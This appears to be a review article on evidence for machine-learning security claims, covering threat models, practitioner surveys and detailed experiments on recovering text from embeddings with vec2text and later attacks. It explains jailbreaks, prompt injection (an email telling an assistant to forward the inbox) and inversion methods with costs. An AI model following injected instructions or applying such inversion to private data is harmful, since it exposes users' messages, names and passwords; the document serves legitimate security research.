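# Empirical evidence for the security properties of deployed machine learning systems

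## What a security claim about a machine learning system says

Machine learning security is the branch of computer security that covers systems whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as language models, image classifiers and search tools. Most users of large language models do not run the models themselves. A provider hosts the model and sells access through an API, an interface that other programs can call, and developers build products on top. Providers, developers and users all rely on the assumption that an attacker cannot copy the model, read another customer's prompts or use prompts to bypass its safety rules. The evidence for these assumptions ranges from mathematical proof to an absence of complaints.

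A company that stores its customers' support messages might want to route each new message to whoever handled similar ones before. It runs every message through a model that produces an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. "The parcel never came" and "where is my delivery?" get similar embeddings although they share no words. A *vector database* stores the embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a new one. To protect privacy, the company then deletes the messages and keeps only the embeddings, believing that nothing readable remains. Researchers call rebuilding a message from its embedding *embedding inversion*. Experiments can test whether this is possible, but to choose the right experiment, the company first has to state exactly what it believes.

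### The parts of a security property

The claim "nothing readable remains" does not specify five things. The *asset* could be the full wording of the messages, the names in them, or just the fact that a customer mentioned an illness. The *attacker* could be a thief with a copy of the database or an employee of the firm that hosts it. Their *access* might be limited to the numbers, or they might also be able to send their own texts to the same embedding model and see which numbers come back. Their *goal* might be an exact copy of a message or a rough idea of its topic. The *effort* they spend might be an hour on a laptop or a month on a rented cluster.

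A *security property* specifies all of these. For example, someone who holds a copy of the database and can query the same embedding model without limit cannot recover any customer's name with $1,000 of computing. The description of the attacker, including their access and budget, is the *threat model*. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, uses much the same headings: the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A *defence claim* is the statement that some protection gives a system a certain security property, together with the evidence for it. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a guide to arguing that software is fit for its purpose, similarly requires that a claim can be evaluated as true or false and that arguments link it to objective evidence.

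Changing one part changes the claim. The company's claim might hold against a thief who has only the numbers but fail against an employee of the embedding provider.

Researchers disagree about how to treat the attacker's effort. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) takes the view of systems security that nobody can secure a system perfectly, so the defender should make an attack cost more than it brings in. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) deliberately gives attackers a large computing budget to test whether a defence works at all. It notes that a defence is far weaker than good encryption if a GPU cluster can break it in 24 hours. Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A defence that fails the second paper's test may still be worth buying if a day on the cluster costs more than the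 asset is worth, but its seller has to state how much it costs to break.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training, and a procedure that turns an input into an output. A *deployed system* is a model in real use together with the software around it, such as filters, caches, access controls and monitoring. A *production service* is a deployed system that a provider runs for customers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted language model into five layers. From the bottom up, the first layer is the training data and the weights. The second is the serving software, which handles many customers' requests at once on shared hardware. The third is the API, which checks who is calling and bills them. The fourth is the developer's application, which assembles the prompt from its own instructions, the user's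 message and any documents it has fetched. The fifth is the output and whatever acts on it.

An attacker can enter at any of these layers, so showing that the bare model is secure or insecure does not show the same for the system. In the example, inversion might be easy, but strict access control on the database might still keep thieves out. An old backup of the original messages would defeat the company's purpose even if inversion were impossible. Components also interact. Evtimov and colleagues, who studied deployed systems with millions of users, point out that models often act on one another's outputs, so when one fails to stop an invalid input, the next processes it as if it were valid.

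### Access and attacks

An attacker with *white-box* access, such as someone who downloads an openly published model, can see its weights and internal values. They can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output, and use them to move the output towards what they want. An attacker with *black-box* access, such as an ordinary API customer, can only send inputs and read outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who receive the model's scores for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from those who see only the finished text. The full set of scores carries much more information than the text, so a provider's choice of which fields its API returns affects security.

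A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to break its provider's rules, for example by putting a forbidden request inside a piece of fiction. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in content that the model will process on the user's behalf, such as a line in an email telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox. Zhou and colleagues also use the term when a user overrides a developer's instructions, but Nasr and colleagues use it only for attacks on the user, which is clearer. A *side channel* leaks information through timing, size or some other by-product of the intended output. If a server answers faster when it has recently processed the same opening words, a stranger can test a guess at someone else's prompt by timing the reply.

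*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated scoring rule and budget. A vendor could truthfully report either rate, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a tester tries 50 wordings of each of 100 forbidden requests, and 60 of the requests succeed with exactly one wording each. The rate is 1.2% per attempt (60 out of 5,000) and 60% per goal.

The source of the attempts also matters. A *static attack* predates the defence or takes no account of it. Usually, the tester replays a list of old jailbreak prompts. In an *adaptive attack*, someone studies the particular defence and designs or optimises the attack to get past it. For example, if a filter looks for certain phrases, an adaptive attacker finds out which phrases trigger it and words the request differently.

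### Why refuting is easier than supporting

One working attack refutes a security claim if the attacker stayed within the threat model. For example, the company's claim is false if a researcher recovers names from its database with the access and the $1,000 that the company allowed for. An attack that needs the embedding model's weights would not refute the claim, because the claim assumed an attacker without them.

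Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that security means certain events will not happen, and that a period without incidents doesn't show that they won't happen later. He had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record is compatible with a good password and with a bad one that nobody has tried to guess.

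Kang and Kim (2026), in the preprint *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the claim that a program $P$ has an exploit as $\exists w\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,w)$, where $w$ is an input plus a number of steps on which the program does something forbidden. This is a $\Sigma_1$ ("there exists") statement, and anyone can confirm it by running a single such $w$. The claim that the program is safe is $\forall w\,\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,w)$, a $\Pi_1$ ("for every") statement, which requires a proof because no finite list of harmless inputs can establish it. Kang and Kim show that any automatic searcher that gives up after a computable number of attempts will report "nothing found" for infinitely many programs that do have an exploit. The exploits it does report are always real. Training the searcher better lets it find more exploits in the same number of attempts, but does not make its remaining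 negative results trustworthy.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program, so it does not rule out proving a particular program safe. Also, a model that accepts prompts only up to a fixed length has a finite number of possible inputs, which a tester could in principle run through. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test in practice.

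A failed attack supports a security claim only to the extent that the attacker was strong. Two filters may each have survived 1,000 attempts, one against a two-year-old list of prompts and the other against people who had read its design documents and had a month to attack it. The second result is much stronger evidence. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Claims about them therefore often state a rate, such as "fewer than 1% of attempts succeed", which a single success does not refute. If every attempt fails, the number of attempts determines how low a rate the result can statistically support.

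Herley also argues that one breach can refute the claim that a security measure is sufficient against some attack, but nothing can refute the claim that a measure is necessary. If a consultant tells the company that it must encrypt its embeddings or suffer a breach, ten years without encryption or a breach do not prove the consultant wrong. New attacks can therefore always add countermeasures to the list of recommendations, but no observation can remove one. Writing down specific security goals helps, since one can check whether a system meets them, but an attacker may use a route the goals don't cover. For that reason, *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives every security claim a lifetime, because the claim holds for a given system and a given model of the attack, and either may need revising.

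### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers settled long ago that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form: the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Nasr and colleagues apply the same assumption to defences for language models.

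The principle needs some interpretation for machine learning, because most defences have no key. It does not require a provider to give its weights to every tester, since the weights of a hosted filter can count as a permitted secret. Petitcolas offers a more general reading, that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Suppose the company with the support messages hopes that a thief will not know which embedding model it used. The model's name appears in its source code and on its invoices. If the name gets out, the company cannot switch to another model and recompute the embeddings, because it has deleted the texts.

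Real attackers often do not know a system's design, and finding it out takes time. In the terms of Evtimov and colleagues, secrecy adds to the attacker's costs. But the first leak removes this protection against all attackers at once, and a test that depends on secrecy measures how well the company keeps the design secret.

### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on security claims about machine learning.

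- Surveys ask practitioners what they believe and what they protect, which shows where people rely on an assumption, whether or not it is true.
- In laboratory experiments, researchers attack a system they control. This can establish that an attack is possible and which conditions it needs.
- Live measurements probe production services from outside and show how a real service behaved on the day. The provider may change it the following week.
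- Retests, in which a second team attacks a published defence, show how much of the original result was due to weak attacks.
- Red-team exercises, authorised attempts to break a system, show what skilled people found within the time and the rules they had.
- Incident reports prove that an attack worked on real victims. They cover only what somebody noticed and disclosed, so they say little about frequency.
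- Proofs cover every attacker that fits a mathematical description, including those nobody has thought of.

Proofs avoid the asymmetry, but only within their assumptions. Herley distinguishes two kinds of assumption. If a proof assumes that attackers cannot solve some hard problem and they can, a successful attack will expose the mistake. If it assumes that attackers can do something they can't, such as obtain a file of passwords, nothing ever reveals the error, and the defender keeps defending against it unnecessarily. A proof can also describe a simpler system than the one in operation. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) accepts this gap and proposes narrowing it step by step, using counterexamples from real systems.

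### Six assumptions

The table lists six assumptions that operators of machine learning systems commonly make, each with an attacker who would have reason to test it. The attackers differ considerably in what they can see. The author of a malicious web page may never communicate with the model's provider, while a storage firm already holds the embeddings it would need for an attack.

| Assumption | Attacker and access | What would refute it |
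|---|---|---|
| Embeddings are unreadable | Someone with a copy of the vector database, perhaps also able to query the embedding model | Recovery of the original text, or of names and facts in it |
| The API hides the weights | A customer who sends queries and reads text or scores | Recovery of some of the weights, or of details of the model's architecture |
| Training data stays inside the model | A customer who sends queries and reads text or scores | Passages of training data in the output, or a reliable way to tell whether a given record was in the training set |
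| Customers are isolated from one another | Another customer on the same servers who can time responses, or an eavesdropper who sees the size of encrypted packets | Recovery of any part of someone else's prompt or answer |
| The model keeps instructions apart from data | The author of a web page, document or email that the model processes | The model acts on the author's instructions against the user's interest |
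| Filters and refusals hold | A user who can send any prompt and try again | Output that the provider's rules forbid |

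## Surveys of what practitioners assume and protect

People who build machine learning systems decide which of these six assumptions to test and which to take on trust. Six studies published between 2020 and 2026 asked them about security. Most of the answers predate the widespread use of language models in companies, and they come largely from people who built classifiers, forecasting tools and similar systems, so they reflect how practitioners thought a few years ago.

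The studies cover a few attacks that researchers had already catalogued. In *poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. In *evasion*, the attacker slightly alters an input to a trained model so that the model misjudges it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. *Model stealing* means sending a model many queries and training a copy on its answers. *Membership inference* reveals whether a given record was in the training data, and *model inversion* reconstructs some of that data from the model.

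### Who answered

Three of the six are interview studies. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and government. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) held 15 interviews of about 40 minutes at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Participants drew their system on a digital whiteboard and discussed where someone might attack it. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) hired 21 data scientists and engineers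 on the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The job advert did not mention security, so an existing interest in it could not be a reason for signing up.

The other three used questionnaires. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) had the largest sample, 139 unpaid participants recruited mostly by direct message in online communities for practitioners. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) had the smallest, 12 professionals who responded to posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity or to a notice on a university's alumni board. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed practitioners online after a pilot with 41 people at AI companies and 32 students. Grosse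 and colleagues put the main sample of that survey at 83, while Kakkad and colleagues put it at 72.

### A remote threat

In Kumar and colleagues' survey, all 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. A security analyst at one organisation said that its main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

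Two years later, Grosse and colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months. About half (49.6%) answered "low" or "very low", and 17.2% answered "high" or "very high". The researchers didn't find that respondents still thought of such attacks as futuristic, but respondents worried more about ordinary security. When respondents described their most pressing security challenges, the researchers counted 21 mentions of attacks specific to machine learning, 35 of conventional problems such as access control, and 52 of problems with data, many of them too vague to classify.

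Of the 139 respondents, 24 reported that someone had circumvented their AI system, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Three of the five described evasion, but two of those cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. One of the two poisoning cases was more convincing. Workers who labelled training data at a partner firm felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. The other 19 answers were too vague to interpret or described conventional incidents, such as data breaches and intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

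Seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motive or ability. One, who worked on medical software, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

Some of this doubt is reasonable. When Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why they thought an attack was irrelevant, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data. Several people dismissed model stealing because they offered no API to their models. These are rough threat models, but their conclusions may well be right if the underlying facts are.

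In other cases the reasoning was wrong. An engineer in Mink and colleagues' study, whose company offered its models through an API, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers before adversarial examples became a danger, but black-box access is often enough to construct them. One of Bieringer and colleagues' participants ran a service that let the public upload images. He said people might try to get round its checks, but his company had not seen much of that yet, so poisoning was "not really a concern". As with Herley's fifteen years with a weak password, seeing few attacks does not show that a system is secure.

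### Somebody else's field

Several of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' study knew that training data could leak but had never heard that a trained model could itself be a security risk. One called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Only one participant reported that their company had a team responsible for handling attacks on models. Others assigned the job to the IT department, the web developers, a security programmer or the owner of the company, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning.

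A poisoning attack begins during data collection, defenders have to catch it then or during training, and the damage appears only once the model is in use. Companies often assign these stages to separate teams, which makes poisoning harder to defend against. Some data scientists did not know how colleagues had gathered or processed the data, and several assumed it was safe because it came from a client or from inside the company. A manager at a bank said his team had never worked on a project with the security team.

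Four of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study placed responsibility for security with others, such as the client. Some of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed left it to their suppliers. Many security analysts expected software libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook to resist attacks on models already, and one customer of a hosted machine learning service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Ten of the 28 organisations built on hosted services. The interviews do not show what the providers had tested, and customers who assume that the testing has been done have no reason to ask about it.

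Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners' awareness of security and privacy rose with years of working in the field but not with the level of academic education. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, the 40 respondents who claimed knowledge of attacks on machine learning were more worried about the individual attacks and had put more protections in place than the other 99. Grosse and colleagues leave open whether knowledge makes people careful or careful people go and learn about attacks.

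### Testing one's own model

Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which seems to count three government bodies that gave no usable answer as lacking the tools.

Only one of the 21 participants in a study by Mink and colleagues had tested a model for vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored a deployed model for attacks. Most did test their models in other ways, and one data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke his. But the usual checks measure accuracy on ordinary data or look for accidental bad inputs, such as negative numbers and odd formats. A model can label 99% of ordinary photographs correctly and still fail on nearly every photograph that an attacker has altered to fool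 it, because accuracy is averaged over inputs that no attacker chose.

Some teams had protections without thinking of them as such. Eight of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study described a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, often introduced for another reason. To improve his model, one participant retrained it on inputs it was unsure about. Nine of the 15 believed that techniques they already used would work as defences, but the researchers did not test whether they would.

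Expense and reduced accuracy deterred practitioners who knew about defences. One analyst in Mink and colleagues' study would not accept a defence that made his bank forecasts worse, because they had to be as accurate as possible. A participant at a defence contractor estimated that a team able to protect models properly would cost millions of dollars a year. Many of the others wanted defences built into the software they already used, but none knew of any such tools, although open-source libraries for testing models against attacks already existed.

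### Which attacks worry people

In the literature review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) writes that most attack research deals with evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Three of the surveys contain counts relevant to this claim.

| Study | What respondents answered | Poisoning | Copying the model | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
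| Kumar and colleagues | Which one attack would hurt the organisation most (28 organisations) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Grosse and colleagues | Their most pressing security challenges, in their own words (139 people) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Which attack on neural networks they thought most typical (8 people) | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Poisoning comes first in all three rows, which supports that half of the claim. Theft ranks above evasion only among the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, and their counts for all attacks add up to 29 although each of the 28 organisations had one choice. The other two rows contain so few mentions of theft and evasion that their order could easily be due to chance. The questions also differ, and someone can consider an attack typical without being worried about it.

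Kumar and colleagues suggest that practitioners fear poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and began posting abuse after users fed it abusive messages. A financial firm that used machine learning to recommend products told the researchers it feared something similar. They attribute the low rank of evasion partly to the sample, which included no makers of cars or drones, whose products could crash because of a doctored road sign. The rankings may therefore reflect the respondents' businesses more than the relative danger of the attacks.

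Appel reports that almost two thirds of the practitioners in Boenisch and colleagues' survey rated security as important or very important, but that 24% had heard of none of the four attacks listed. The questionnaire described each attack, so unfamiliar names alone can't explain the 24%.

### How far to trust the answers

The samples are small and not random. Even if the 21 people in Mink and colleagues' study had been a random sample of practitioners, finding nobody who monitors for attacks would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 13% of all practitioners doing so. Mink and colleagues make no claim about frequency. They aimed to find out what stands in the way of defences, and a few detailed interviews can be enough for that.

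Kakkad and colleagues report that people with a background in cybersecurity are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but their evidence is weak. They ran six statistical tests on 12 people, and the two about cybersecurity gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. Neither is significant after the usual correction for running six tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The larger study by Grosse and colleagues found an association in the same direction and is better evidence.

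Self-selection probably makes practitioners look more aware than they are. Nine people Grosse and colleagues contacted declined to take part because they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant to them. Self-report adds to the problem. The same questionnaire included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still called it highly relevant. Follow-up questions in the interviews revealed similar errors. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images and other data.

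Secrecy probably biases the findings the other way, making defences look weaker than they are. Two multinational companies refused Bieringer and colleagues' request for interviews after internal risk assessments, and one person turned down Grosse and colleagues for reasons of confidentiality. A firm with strong protections has little reason to describe them to strangers. Data scientists rarely spoke to the security team and may not know what protections their firm has, so a data scientist's report of having no defence is weaker evidence than it seems. Kumar and colleagues interviewed both groups, which is the best safeguard against this problem in any of the six studies.

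Questionnaire answers don't show whether a protection works. A company may encrypt everything and still leak data, and a company that has never heard of membership inference may be safe from it because only its own staff can query the model.

### Language models and agents

Kakkad and colleagues published the newest of the six studies in February 2026, but they recruited some respondents at a conference in 2023 and asked about regression models, decision trees and neural networks in general. None of the six was designed to study teams that deploy language models or agents (models that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails), so they leave open whether such teams think differently.

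Some of the old reasons for not worrying no longer apply to systems built on language models. A company that uses a hosted model did not collect the training data and can't inspect it, so it can't rule out that outsiders had access to it. An assistant that reads web pages takes in text written by strangers. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners tended to describe whole workflows, sometimes with several models in a chain, while researchers mostly studied one model in isolation. Thinking about whole workflows should help people who now have to secure a language model together with its filters, documents and tools.

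The older questionnaires also covered only two of the six assumptions. The lists of attacks that Kumar, Boenisch, Grosse and their colleagues showed to respondents include model theft and training data leakage, but not prompt injection, leaks between customers of the same service, or the recovery of text from stored embeddings.

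## Laboratory experiments on recovering text from embeddings

The assumption that text cannot be recovered from a stored embedding is easier to test than most security assumptions. A researcher can embed a text, run an attack on the embedding alone, and compare the output with the original. Several groups have done this since 2020, with increasingly strong attacks.

Embeddings seem unreadable partly because they have a fixed length. GTR-base, an openly published embedding model that many of the experiments use, produces 768 numbers whether the text is three words or a page. Training also places texts with similar meanings close together, which suggests that the model keeps the meaning and drops the wording. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* describes a company that sends an outside database only the embeddings of its customer documents, which look like random numbers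 to the company.

An embedding's fixed length does not ensure that the wording of a short text is lost. An embedding of 768 32-bit numbers can hold 24,576 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 15.6 bits, so a text of 32 tokens needs about 500 bits, or about 2% of that capacity. Only experiments can show whether training discards the wording.

Song and Raghunathan ran an early experiment in 2020 on models with few layers. Their attack predicted which words a text contained but not their order, so it could not tell "the doctor sued the patient" from "the patient sued the doctor". According to *LAGO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attack recovered at most 70% of the input. It did worse on newer embedding models and never returned a complete text.

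### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set out to recover whole texts with the words in order. Their attack, vec2text, assumes an attacker who has a stolen embedding $e$ and can query the embedding model $\phi$ that produced it, without seeing its weights. The attacker looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

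$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, such as embeddings, point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical. Two different texts could in principle have the same embedding, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence that this caused problems. An attacker whose guess has an embedding with a similarity of 1 to the target embedding can therefore be confident, without seeing the original text, that the guess matches it.

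There are about $10^{150}$ possible texts of 32 tokens, so the attacker can't try them all. Instead, vec2text trains two language models.

For the attack on GTR, Morris and colleagues cut five million Wikipedia passages to 32 tokens each, embedded them, and trained the first model, a language model with about 235 million parameters, to write each passage from its embedding. Its outputs tend to have the right topic and many of the right words, but they almost never match the passage exactly.

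The second model corrects. To train it, the researchers embedded the first model's guesses and taught the second to turn each guess into the true passage. It receives the target embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. If $x^{(t)}$ is the guess after $t$ corrections, the next guess comes from

$$x^{(t+1)} \sim p\left(x \mid e,\ \phi(x^{(t)}),\ e - \phi(x^{(t)}),\ x^{(t)}\right)$$

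The attacker embeds the new guess, feeds it back to the second model, and repeats this until the similarity stops rising.

In an invented example where embeddings have only two numbers, the stored message "Anna's parcel is late" has the embedding (0.60, 0.80).

| Guess | Its embedding | Similarity to target | Target minus guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| My order is late | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | (−0.20, 0.20) |
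| Anna's order is late | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.999 | (−0.04, 0.03) |
| Anna's parcel is late | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | (0, 0) |

The individual numbers in a real embedding usually have no obvious meaning. The correcting model learns from millions of examples which changes in wording correspond to which differences in the numbers.

An attack that follows a single guess can get stuck, so the strongest version keeps several guesses. With eight guesses, the model proposes eight corrections of each, and the attacker keeps the eight corrections whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

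### What vec2text recovered

Morris and colleagues attacked GTR and text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model that OpenAI offered through its API. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text | First guess only | 50 corrections of one guess | 50 corrections, several guesses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, web passages, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
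| ada-002, web passages, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The often-quoted 92% figure applies to short passages of the kind the attack trained on. Longer texts are harder to recover exactly, though much of their content still comes back. At 81 tokens, the attack scored 84 out of 100 on *token F1*, which measures how many tokens the recovered text shares with the original. On 128-token news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on, it scored 51.5.

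The researchers also tested vec2text on more sensitive text, hospital notes from a public research database. The publishers had removed the patients' names, and another team had inserted fake ones. From GTR embeddings of the first 32 tokens, vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. In one note that it nearly recovered, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". The Wikipedia test used the same embedding model and text length, so the drop in exact recovery from 92% to 26% shows how much the attack depends on training on similar text.

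The company with the support messages claimed that a thief could not recover any customer's name from its embeddings with $1,000 of computing. Given these results, that claim is almost certainly false if the company used GTR and its messages were about 32 tokens long. The slowest of Morris and colleagues' models took two days to train on four graphics processors (GPUs). Training two models at that speed would take 384 GPU-hours, or about $400 if a GPU rents for $1 an hour. Embedding five million passages of 70 tokens cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

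### The replication

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the experiments with the code and trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They exactly recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages (92.0% in the original study) and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages (8.0% in the original). They did not retrain the models, so their results confirm the measurements but do not show that another team could build an equally good attack from the published description.

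Morris and colleagues had not released the model behind the 60.9% result for ada-002 on short texts. Seputis and colleagues substituted the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8% of the short passages. Both released models worked best on texts of the length they were trained on. This makes the attack less convenient but is a weak defence, because a thief could train models for several lengths, run them all on each stolen embedding, and keep the guess whose own embedding is most similar to the stolen one.

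The replication often found less leakage than the original on unfamiliar kinds of text. It measured leakage with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share. The score on questions from the website Quora was 95.1, close to the original 95.5, but on biomedical articles it was 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original study used versions of the models with more training, and found that some of its samples contained only 90 texts.

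They also tested the attacks on passwords, using 1,000 from each of three strength classes in a list leaked from a web host in 2015. The attack on ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR recovered none, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They embedded each password on its own, so the result does not show whether a password inside a longer message would be as easy to recover.

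### Commercial embedding models in 2026

OpenAI and its competitors have since released other embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text to recover text from the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR. They used 800 samples from each of five categories of text, all 60 to 80 characters long so that length would not distort the comparison. They counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

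| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts are requests to a chatbot, not medical records. They contain words such as "symptom" or "hospital", and many follow a stock pattern.

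The results show that an outsider can recover text from current commercial embeddings through the ordinary API, but they are poor evidence about which embedding model is safest. GTR has the lowest rate in every row, yet the original vec2text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes used a weaker version of the attack, with at most five corrections of a single guess. They also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on texts of perhaps 15 to 20. The replication had shown that such a mismatch can ruin the attack, so a different training length might change the ranking of the models.

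With 800 samples, the sampling error on the 47.4% figure is only about 3.5 percentage points. But the researchers trained the attack once for each embedding model, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs, so repeating it many times would take a lot of computing time.

### Telling leakage from guessing

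An attack like vec2text contains a language model, which can write plausible sentences without any embedding. If the stored text is "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes?", the embedding might convey only that the text is a question about diabetes symptoms. The model could guess the remaining words from the usual wording of such questions, and the text would still count as recovered exactly.

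A standard way to separate what the attack recovers from the embeddings from what the model already knows about such texts is to shuffle the embeddings. The attack receives the embedding of another text from the same collection, and its output is scored against the original text as before. Any remaining score comes from the model's general knowledge. A related control gives the attack no embedding at all. Elaasar and Lopes list both among the baselines they did not run, so their experiment cannot show how much of the score came from the embeddings.

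For exact matches, the missing baseline leaves less doubt about whether the embeddings leak information. A model given the wrong embedding would rarely produce the right one of 800 sentences by chance, unless the collection contained many duplicates. The 47.4% exact-match rate must therefore depend on information in the embeddings, but it is unclear how detailed that information is.

The doubt is greater for scores that give credit for similarity. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScores above 87 out of 100 for all their prose categories and all three embedding models. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context, and unrelated English sentences can score well above 50. On paraphrased instructions embedded with GTR, the attack scored 91.1 but recovered only 8.1% exactly. Without a shuffled run, it is unclear whether 91.1 is far above or only slightly above the score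 for a wrong text.

For privacy, the difference between recovering text from an embedding and guessing it matters most when the text contains unpredictable details, such as a customer's surname or account number. A language model can guess a common phrase like "What are the symptoms of" from patterns in its training data, but it can't guess those details. A high recovery rate on formulaic questions is therefore weak evidence of how many surnames an attacker would recover.

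Morris and colleagues trained a version of the correcting model that never saw the embeddings of its own guesses. After 50 corrections it had recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal version. The improvement therefore came largely from comparing embeddings, and little of it came from turning guesses into more natural English. The attack also worked almost as well when it started from a random string of tokens, recovering 50.0% of the texts after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% with the usual first guess.

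The recovered names and passwords are even better evidence. A model trained on Wikipedia cannot guess which fake name somebody inserted into a hospital note, except by favouring common names. A model trained on web passages is unlikely to produce someone's password unless the embedding contains information about it. It is therefore well established that GTR and ada-002 embeddings leak the wording of their source text. Embeddings from text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed probably do too, but a shuffled baseline and a count of recovered names would settle this with little extra work.

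### Attacks that need less access

vec2text requires millions of pairs of texts and embeddings from the model under attack, and a new round of training for every embedding model. Three later methods relax these requirements, but they recover the content of a text and seldom its exact wording.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSInvert, an attack that needs no training for each embedding model but still queries it. An ordinary language model proposes continuations of a sentence, one token at a time. The attack embeds each partial sentence and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the stolen embedding. It then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A small correcting model, which the attacker trains once and can reuse against any embedding model, merges the attempts into a final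 text.

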